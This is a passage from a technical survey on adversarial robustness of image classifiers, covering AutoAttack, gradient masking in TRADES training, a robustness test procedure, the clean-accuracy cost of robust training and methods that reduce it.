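Few researchers will restart an attack 10,000 times. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks with different weaknesses instead of relying on so many restarts.

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy (APGD-CE) adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set points it halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and it then continues from the best point so far. It exposes networks that seemed robust only because of a badly chosen step size.
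- Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (APGD-DLR) replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of score differences, which exposes flat losses.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, treating the decision boundary as linear around the current point. It uses the gradients of the scores rather than of a loss, so it can work where PGD stalls.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries. It needs the class scores but no gradients, so a rough loss hinders it less.

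In its basic form, the loss in APGD-DLR is

−(z_y − z_r) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_r is the highest score of any wrong class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For scores of 20, 10 and 0, with the correct class first, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying the scores by ten leaves it at −0.5, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would almost vanish. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

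The table shows the accuracies, in per cent, of three CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested. One was trained with TRADES at β = 6, and the other two with defences by Atzmon and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues.

| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9 | 55.3 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 59.4 | 53.1 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
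| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

The TRADES row shows a healthy pattern, in which the gradient-based attacks give similar results and Square Attack is weaker than all of them. On the second network, the cross-entropy attack hardly works because the gradient is zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective on this network. On the third network, FAB never succeeds, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beats every gradient-based attack.

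AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of the 49 deterministic networks in the study, and the drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them. Its most dependable component, APGD-DLR, was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on the same network. APGD-CE, the component most similar to standard PGD, was up to 89 points behind.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. Its estimate of robust accuracy is known to be close to the true value for an MNIST network trained to be provably robust. AutoAttack left 93.96% of images correctly classified, and a formal verifier had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Most networks have no such proof for comparison.

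### Unstable runs of TRADES

The loss in TRADES closely resembles that of adversarial logit pairing. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that TRADES can also mask gradients, and that whether it does depends partly on chance. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 twice with the same settings (β = 3, batches of 256 images, a learning rate of 0.1) but different random seeds. The results are accuracies in per cent.

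| Test | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| PGD-10 | 24.4 | 28.7 |
| APGD-CE | 23.9 | 19.2 |
| APGD-DLR | 21.3 | 18.9 |
| FAB | 21.7 | 19.2 |
| Square Attack | 24.3 | 12.2 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 20.3 | 10.4 |

Under AutoAttack, the unstable run is only half as robust as the stable one, even though its clean and PGD-10 accuracy are higher. Square Attack accounts for most of the drop in accuracy. The usual practice of saving the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy makes the problem worse, because gradient masking raises that accuracy.

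Li and colleagues then ran training ten times for each of several settings. They called a run unstable if accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten for each setting.

| β | Batch 128, rate 0.01 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
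| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The number of classes also matters. With batches of 256, one run in six was unstable on CIFAR-10 at β = 1, and none at β = 3 or 6. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all three runs were unstable at β = 3.

The learning rate was constant in these experiments, whereas most published recipes cut it during training. When it was cut twice, all three CIFAR-100 runs at β = 1 were unstable, averaging 28.8% under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack. None of the three runs at β = 3 was unstable, nor were any at β = 6. The usual setting, β = 6 with a falling learning rate, therefore looks fairly safe, though an occasional failure could easily not show up in three runs. Results for small β that rest on PGD alone, including the lower end of the β sweep in the TRADES paper, are more suspect.

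To diagnose the problem, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced it to measure how much further an attack could raise the loss if the loss were linear around x′:

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g

Here g is the gradient of the loss at x′, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute entries. For a two-pixel image with g = (3, −1), if the attack has moved the pixels by +ε and −ε, FOSC is 4ε − 4ε = 0, and the attack has converged. If it has moved both by +ε, FOSC is 4ε − 2ε = 2ε, because lowering the second pixel would still raise the loss.

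In the unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 while PGD-10 accuracy barely changed. The gradients at different steps of the same attack began to point in different directions, as they would on a rough loss surface. In some epochs, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. The KL penalty's contribution to the weight updates spiked at the same time, while the label loss's contribution stayed steady. Li and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the attack used in training.

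If the penalty causes the masking, giving it more weight should make masking more common, but instability was most frequent at small β. Perhaps a small β leaves the network close to ordinary training, where masking lowers the penalty without sacrificing clean accuracy. The unstable run's higher clean accuracy is consistent with this, but nobody appears to have tested it.

Some runs recovered by themselves after a large weight update. The proposed repair imitates this:

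1. After each epoch, compute FOSC on validation images.
2. If it exceeds a threshold, do not save that checkpoint as the best one.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which forces a large update.

The repair raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0% for the seeds that had produced unstable runs, almost matching stable runs (20.1%). Not saving masked checkpoints may account for part of this gain, although FOSC also returned to normal straight after the noise. Adversarial weight perturbation, which reduces robust overfitting, did not solve the problem.

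No independent study has yet confirmed the finding. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review and testing toolkit, treats it as established but reports no new TRADES runs. Croce and Hein's TRADES results do not contradict it, because their CIFAR-10 network used β = 6, where Li and colleagues also found no masking with their default batch size.

### A test procedure

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist that includes varied attacks, attacks adapted to the defence, and checks for convergence. Croce and Hein found that researchers can try to follow this checklist and still overstate robustness. The cases above suggest the following order of work.

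1. Run AutoAttack on the full test set and report its four parts separately as well as together. For a classifier with random components, average the gradient over repeated runs; Croce and Hein used 20.
2. Compare white-box attacks, which use the network's weights, with black-box attacks, which see only its outputs. A white-box attacker has strictly more information, so a black-box attack that does better is strong evidence of masking. The reverse result proves little. SPSA, which estimates gradients from outputs, left MNIST logit squeezing at 54.1%, far above the 5.0% that restarts of PGD eventually reached.
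3. Increase the number of steps and restarts until accuracy levels off, then enlarge the budget until accuracy reaches zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one network kept 16% accuracy under an attack that could change every pixel across its full range, which only a failing attack can explain. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) also checks that attacks with many steps beat attacks with one.
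4. Compute FOSC at the end of the attack, together with the size of the gradient. A high FOSC means that the attack stopped too early. A low one is reassuring only if the gradient is not close to zero, because FOSC is also zero on a flat loss.
5. Train with several seeds and test each network. Three seeds would almost certainly reveal a failure that affects 70% of runs, but would miss one that affects 10% of runs 73% of the time.
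6. Design an attack for the particular defence. For a consistency-trained network, this could mean attacking score differences instead of the divergence used in training, or rescaling the scores.
7. Check that the researchers chose the checkpoint on held-out images, and preferably with something stronger than a short PGD attack.

Step 6 is the hardest to standardise and has the best record of exposing weak defences. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adaptive attacks broke seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference and all thirteen defences in a later study.

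Current papers usually carry out some of the steps in this list. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, varies PGD from 1 to 200 steps and the budget from 2/255 to 64/255, and reports AutoAttack. Steps 1 and 3 of the list require only computing time, so there is little reason to omit them.

### A ten-point gap in published results

Tack and colleagues' penalty on differences between predictions for attacked augmentations is a good test case. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for their wide CIFAR-10 network at the end of training. "Consistency" includes the richer augmentation, and CW is an attack that maximises the difference between the highest wrong-class score and the correct-class score.

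| Training | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack | PGD-100 minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.80 | 49.25 | 45.62 | 4.18 |
| + consistency | 58.41 | 56.38 | 52.36 | 6.05 |
| TRADES | 50.89 | 50.88 | 46.17 | 4.72 |
| + consistency | 58.19 | 54.84 | 51.94 | 6.25 |
| MART | 49.06 | 48.05 | 44.96 | 4.10 |
| + consistency | 62.81 | 57.46 | 52.41 | 10.40 |

Under PGD-100, MART with consistency is 4.4 points ahead of adversarial training with consistency, but this apparent advantage disappears under AutoAttack, where the two are within 0.05 points of each other. The augmentation and penalty together still improve MART under AutoAttack, but by 7.5 points rather than the 13.8 measured under PGD-100.

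The gap of 10.4 points shows that PGD-100 greatly overstates this network's robustness, but not that the network masks gradients as the unstable TRADES runs did. CW also uses gradients, and it closes about half of the gap by optimising a different loss. Increasing cross-entropy may be a poor way to reach this network's decision boundary. Running PGD for more steps would not have revealed the problem, since going from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

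The separate result for Square Attack would help decide between these explanations. An accuracy well below 57% would point to masking, and one well above would suggest that the gradients are usable and PGD had the wrong objective. Tack and colleagues tested their smaller models against attacks computed on another network. MART with consistency kept 72.2% accuracy under these attacks, compared with 59.5% under white-box PGD-100. They take this as evidence against masking, but attacks transferred from another network are usually weak, so the result rules out only the most blatant cases.

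A separate concern is that their "best" checkpoints were selected on the test images, because the experiments used no validation set. Rice and colleagues' results suggest that the resulting bias is small, and it does not affect the final checkpoints in the table.

### Automating the tests

Several recent projects aim to make thorough testing depend less on the tester's skill. Talluri's toolkit screens a network for gradient masking before running the more computationally intensive attacks. The screen is less reliable than its reported detection rate of 92% implies. Its main measure is labelled FOSC but is only the average length of the loss gradient, and Talluri chose the alarm threshold to reach that rate on 12 known cases.

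One of its two alarms among ten public CIFAR-10 networks also looks false. The alarm was for a network by Wong and colleagues with 43.2% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, the gradient-based attacks reduced that network's accuracy to between 43% and 46%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it only to 53%, as expected when a network's gradients are usable.

*WMAttack* (Guo, 2026) automatically searches over the choice of attack, budget, number of steps and restarts within a fixed amount of computation. Its targets are agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, not image classifiers. On Atari games, the search roughly doubled the normalised loss of reward caused by the attacks, from 0.497 to 1.034. The same idea would suit the third step of the procedure above, where Mosbach and colleagues had to search by hand. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) instead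 proposes testing with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

Language models may eventually take over the design of adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break published defences when given the defences' code. The best combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises but only 37% of real ones. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model the paper names, broke 30% of the real defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

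## Measuring and reducing the accuracy cost

A robust network can still be a poor choice if it misclassifies too many ordinary images. Making Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network robust lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Most papers do not report the undefended network's accuracy, so a reader who sees only a clean accuracy of 84% cannot tell whether the defence lowered it by two points or ten. Smoothed classifiers also lose accuracy, mainly because of the noise, but the evidence below concerns training against attacks.

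### Choosing the undefended baseline

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures the accuracy cost for 186 adversarially trained networks from *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone finds one. The cost is the clean accuracy of an undefended baseline minus that of the robust network. The baselines are the best and the median undefended classifiers on public accuracy lists, and an undefended network with the same architecture as the robust one. The table gives the average costs over all the robust networks, in percentage points.

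| Dataset and budget | Networks | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Cost against best | Against median | Against same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

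On ImageNet, the accuracy loss is 17.9 points when measured against the best classifier, twice the loss when measured against the same architecture. The best classifier is CoCa, a very large model trained on images with captions, so much of the 17.9 points reflects CoCa's size and training data. Bunzel also gives a version meant to exclude models with extra training data, but its best ImageNet accuracy is still 91.0%, so the filter evidently failed to remove CoCa.

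The same-architecture comparison is the fairest, but about half of its baselines come from a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. At least one of these substitutes looks wrong. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, the figure used for the same substitute architecture on CIFAR-10. An undefended WideResNet-28-10, a common architecture in this field, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore too high. Using only exact matches lowers it to 14.0 points but leaves just ten networks.

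The measured accuracy loss also depends on how the baseline was trained. Bunzel uses 96.0% for an undefended WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while Croce and colleagues list an undefended network with the same architecture at 94.78%. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks also had extra training data that their baselines lacked, which makes the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. Measuring it properly would require training each network twice on the same data, once with attacks and once without. Bunzel proposes something close to this as future work.

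On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a reasonable estimate of the average accuracy loss under the usual ℓ∞ budgets is about eight points. This estimate covers networks published between 2018 and 2024, and newer ones do better. The ten most robust networks listed for each dataset are about five points less accurate than the median undefended classifier on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 15 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

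### The best published results

In a copy of the RobustBench table from May 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports higher accuracy on both measures, 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust, but its result is missing from the table. It uses a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another.

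Bunzel lists a higher robust accuracy, 75.28%, for MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. RobustBench lists 73.10% for the same network, which is the safer figure to use.

On ImageNet at 4/255, the most robust network in Bunzel's list combines MeanSparse with Swin-L, another transformer, and has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested an adversarially trained Swin-L without MeanSparse on 1,000 images and obtained 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy. That sample is too small to distinguish the two results.

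RobustBench lists the original TRADES network at 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy has since risen by 11 points and robust accuracy by 22. Better training recipes improve both figures, so the trade-off that β controls within one recipe is not a fixed limit. These recipes still include the consistency penalty. Bartoldson and colleagues train with TRADES at β = 5, and Wu, Song and colleagues use β = 3 on CIFAR-10.

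### Features that an attack can reverse

Researchers disagree about why the cost exists. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that accurate and robust classifiers rely on different features. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise;
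- many weak features, for example 10,000 of them, each equal to 0.03y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 does so 99.9% of the time. An accurate classifier therefore uses the weak features. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes these features match those of the other class while barely changing the strong feature.

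Any classifier, however complex, with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 0.95δ/0.05 = 19δ. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both, so it gives up a few points of clean accuracy for a large gain in robustness.

If images work this way, a consistency penalty under attack reduces clean accuracy by making the network ignore useful features that an attack can reverse. β controls how many of these features the network ignores, and more data would not prevent the loss of accuracy.

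People recognise photographs accurately and are rarely fooled by small perturbations, so photographs must contain enough robust features for high accuracy. The example differs from photographs because its only robust feature is, by design, wrong 5% of the time. It still explains why a network might rely on fragile features when nothing in its training discourages this.

### Too few training images

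In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) use the human example to argue that the cost comes from limited data. On CIFAR-10, they find that the difference in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrinks as the labelled training set grows. They then show that adding correctly labelled examples can make even a simple model less accurate.

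Suppose a linear model has three inputs and the correct answer is always the first, x₁. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 0. Many sets of weights fit it, and the standard choice is the one with the smallest norm, (0, 0, 0). Suppose we then add the example (1, 1, 0), with the answer 1. The smallest-norm weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 0), because nothing in the data shows that x₂ is irrelevant.

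Whether this helps depends on the typical size of the inputs. Suppose x₁² averages 1, x₂² averages 9, and the two inputs are uncorrelated. Adding the example then raises the mean squared error from 1 to (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, because it improves the weight on x₁ but creates a false weight on x₂, which varies more. Adversarial training can raise error in a similar way when it adds perturbed images with correct labels.

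Robust self-training corrects this with unlabelled inputs. The model must fit all the labelled examples, including the perturbed ones, while keeping its predictions on the unlabelled inputs as close as possible to the ordinary model's. In the example, x₂ is usually large in the unlabelled inputs, so a weight on it would change many predictions. The best compromise is (0.9, 0.1, 0), with an error of only 0.1.

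Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in linear regression without label noise, a self-trained model never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model. If the distance between two models is the mean squared difference in their predictions, self-training moves the ordinary model to the nearest point that satisfies every constraint. The true model also satisfies every constraint, so this move cannot take the ordinary model further from the true model.

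The proof does not extend to neural networks, but the experiments are consistent with it. On CIFAR-10, self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training at every size of labelled dataset, with the largest gains for the smallest sets. A consistency penalty needs no labels, so this explanation suggests that adding unlabelled images would reduce its accuracy cost without any change to β.

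### Classes that are far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is about 54/255 apart in ℓ∞ distance. A classifier that gives every input the label of its nearest training image would therefore be correct within almost 27/255 of each training image, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

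At least on these images, the label loss and the consistency penalty can both be close to zero. This is impossible in the toy distribution behind TRADES, where neighbouring inputs have opposite labels. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, which either fail to make the classifier smooth enough or fail to generalise to new images. They found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

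Their argument proves that a suitable classifier exists for a finite collection of images, but not that training can find one that works on new images. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels is very robust on its own training set but inaccurate on the test set.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, reach a similar conclusion for whole distributions with two classes. They compare the decision boundaries of the most accurate and the most robust classifiers, with no limit on how complicated either may be. The two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart if the accurate one is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners. Nakkiran had earlier found a severe conflict between accuracy and robustness for linear classifiers and attributed it to their simplicity, and this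 theorem supports that explanation.

This result offers little reassurance for real images. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, d, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The finite-data version requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as ε^(−1.5d), which has more than 6,900 digits for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

### A definition that demands too much

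In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang and colleagues (2022) trace part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the definition of robust error. The usual definition requires the correct answer for x at every point x′ within the perturbation budget. If some of those points are more ambiguous than x, the best possible classifier should be less certain there, but the definition counts this as an error.

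Suppose 90% of people would call an image x a cat, but only 60% would call a perturbed version x′ a cat. A classifier that returned exactly these probabilities would be ideal, but its TRADES penalty would be 0.226β, or 1.36 at β = 6, where 0.226 is the KL divergence between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). Training can reduce this penalty to zero only by making at least one of the two predictions wrong.

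Their alternative, self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the prediction at x′ with the true probabilities at x′. A classifier that returns the true probabilities everywhere then has zero error, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. Robust Alignment, which lets a network's internal response change in proportion to the perturbation, is based on a similar objection to strict invariance.

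Nobody knows the true probabilities at x′, so SCORE has to approximate them. It replaces the KL divergence with a squared distance, for which the triangle inequality limits the effect of the unknown probabilities. The results are mixed. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10 trained this way has 88.61% clean and 61.04% robust accuracy, compared with 87.33% and 60.73% for the same architecture trained on diffusion-generated images. For WideResNet-70-16, SCORE is 0.5 points more accurate on clean images and 0.9 points less accurate under attack.

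The idea matters only if small perturbations change the true probabilities. Perturbations of size 8/255 seldom do so for an arbitrary image, but an attack on a very robust network searches for the ones that might.

### Unlabelled and synthetic images

The limited-data explanation has the strongest practical support. RobustBench lists four WideResNet-70-16 networks that differ mainly in their extra training images, and the table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent.

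| Extra training images | Year | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Unlabelled photographs | 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 100 million from a diffusion model | 2021 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 50 million from a better diffusion model | 2023 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Adding unlabelled photographs, with labels supplied by another classifier, raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7 points, so the extra images evidently helped more than the labelling mistakes hurt. The last two rows suggest that the quality of synthetic images matters more than their number, although other details of training also changed between 2021 and 2023.

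The better diffusion model learned only from CIFAR-10 and saw no other photographs. Its images still provide many more points at which to compare clean and attacked predictions during training, and they prevent the network from memorising a small set. Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images when training a mid-sized vision transformer, ViT-B/2. Without synthetic images, clean accuracy was 77.2% and robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9%. With 90% synthetic images, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%, and training on synthetic images alone gave almost the same results.

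A large training set also changes the effect of β. Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network with TRADES on 50 million synthetic images and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Accuracy (%) | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.21 | 94.35 | 94.07 | 93.39 | 93.07 |
| Robust | 71.22 | 71.31 | 71.06 | 70.98 | 70.69 |

In the original TRADES experiments, a larger β lowered clean accuracy but improved robustness. Here, raising β from 2 to 6 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points without improving robustness. β = 3 was chosen for its robust accuracy, but β = 2 looks better, since its clean accuracy is 0.9 points higher and its robustness is practically the same. The finding may not hold for other architectures, because earlier work with wide residual networks found β = 5 to be best. But anyone who adds synthetic images should search for β again,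 starting from low values.

### Larger networks and a predicted plateau

Larger networks tend to have higher clean and robust accuracy. With the same number of training passes, moving from ViT-B/2 to the larger ViT-L/2 raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 94.75% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%. Training ViT-L/2 five times as long produced the record figures above. On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 reached 82.45% clean accuracy, higher than the 80.75% of an undefended WideResNet-28-10.

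Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this can go. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss,

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. In the main version of the formula, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

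The fit implied that the previous record network was too large for its dataset, so they trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. They used the same amount of computation but more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their best result, 73.71%, used a larger network and 500 million training samples.

Even with perfect synthetic images, the estimate of E was about 0.5, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take an estimated 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the time. The study's best network had used more than 10²¹ operations.

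The predicted plateau is much less certain than the advice on efficient training, because it extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training method. ViT-L/2 later scored 1.3 points higher than the study's best network, which shows that architecture can shift the curve but gives little evidence of where it levels off.

Later scaling work has not tested the plateau. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) compared 36 image classifiers trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, the success rate of attacks fell by 3.2 points with ten times as much data and by 13.4 points with a network ten times as large. Larger networks usually had more data, so the effects overlap. The attacks were visible changes, such as geometric masks and artistic styles, with no limit on their norm. Robustness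 to them is a different property from robustness to perturbations within 8/255.

### Attacked images that fool people

To find out why accuracy might stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. If people would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

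An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently changed what the image showed. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

This supports Pang and colleagues' objection for about 7% of the test set, where penalising a changed prediction would penalise a reasonable answer. It also limits what we can conclude from the distances Yang and colleagues measured. No two CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie within 8/255 of each other, but an attack can alter an image by no more than 8/255 and lead people to assign it to another class.

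The two estimates of 90% may agree partly by luck. The three people belonged to the research team, and they did not classify the other 7,371 attacked images. Their accuracy on the 2,629 attacked images was about 64%, roughly 25% lower than on the clean versions, so they must have misclassified 300 to 400 of the clean versions too. About a third of their error therefore comes from blurry or unusual photographs rather than from the attack.

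Better training could still correct most of the network's errors, because 1,902 of the 2,629 were on images that the study counted as valid. Ambiguous images are therefore not the main obstacle at present.

The overlap in mistakes also does not mean that robust networks classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures for which two robust ImageNet classifiers gave different answers with high confidence, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers tested matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures designed to separate it from another. The average had to be one half, because each person's choice matched exactly one classifier in the pair. A more informative comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the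 time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### Guidance from a diffusion model's features

Besides producing images, a diffusion model can help through its internal features. To remove noise from a picture, it has to compute features that describe the content. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use these features as an additional target for the classifier.

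1. Add a little noise to the clean image, pass it through a frozen diffusion model, and record the features from a middle layer.
2. Attack the image as in TRADES and record the classifier's features for the attacked version.
3. Convert the classifier's features to the diffusion model's format with a small extra network, which learns alongside the classifier.
4. Add a term to the loss that rewards similarity between the two sets of features.

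This method also encourages consistency between a clean and an attacked image, but it compares features instead of class probabilities and adjusts only the attacked image's features. It therefore avoids a side effect of the KL penalty in TRADES, which also pulls the clean prediction towards the attacked one. The diffusion model is used only during training, so it doesn't slow down prediction.

The table gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy in per cent, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

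| Dataset and network | Synthetic images | Clean, without features | Clean, with | Robust, without | Robust, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62 | 89.18 | 55.27 | 57.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12 | 92.32 | 63.35 | 64.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 | 93.17 | 67.31 | 67.86 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35 | 95.13 | 71.31 | 72.03 |
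| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 | 76.30 | 54.34 | 56.42 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67 | 76.86 | 54.88 | 55.53 |

Both accuracies rise in every row. On CIFAR-10, the gain is largest without synthetic images and falls below one percentage point with 20 million or more, which suggests that features and synthetic images partly supply the same information. The ImageNet networks started from weights pretrained on other data, so their results do not show how accurate networks trained only on ImageNet would be.

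Huang and colleagues also tested whether noise alone explains the benefit. They trained the same kind of encoder to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise, and used its features as the target. With 1 million synthetic images, robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, below the 63.4% achieved without a target. The benefit evidently comes from learning to remove the noise.

### Separate learners for clean and attacked images

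TRADES trains one set of weights on two losses at every step. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate copy of the network on each loss and combines the copies by averaging their weights.

1. Train one copy on clean images and the other on attacked images, each with its own learning rate and other settings.
2. After every update, move a third network, the global one, slightly towards a weighted average of the two copies.
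3. From epoch 75 of 120 onwards, periodically reset both copies to the global network's weights and continue.
4. Keep only the global network for use.

The resets matter because averaging the weights of two networks usually gives a useless network if those weights have drifted far apart. The weight in step 2 serves the same purpose as β, and there is no consistency penalty. Training on clean images adds little time because the attack takes most of the computation.

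The table gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy in per cent, separated by a slash.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | TRADES, β = 1 | Separate learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.3 / 44.4 | 87.9 / 40.3 | 89.1 / 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.3 / 46.1 | 87.2 / 49.8 | 91.0 / 52.9 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 57.7 / 25.6 | 61.5 / 21.6 | 66.7 / 26.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.0 / 35.0 | not tested | 65.5 / 35.9 |

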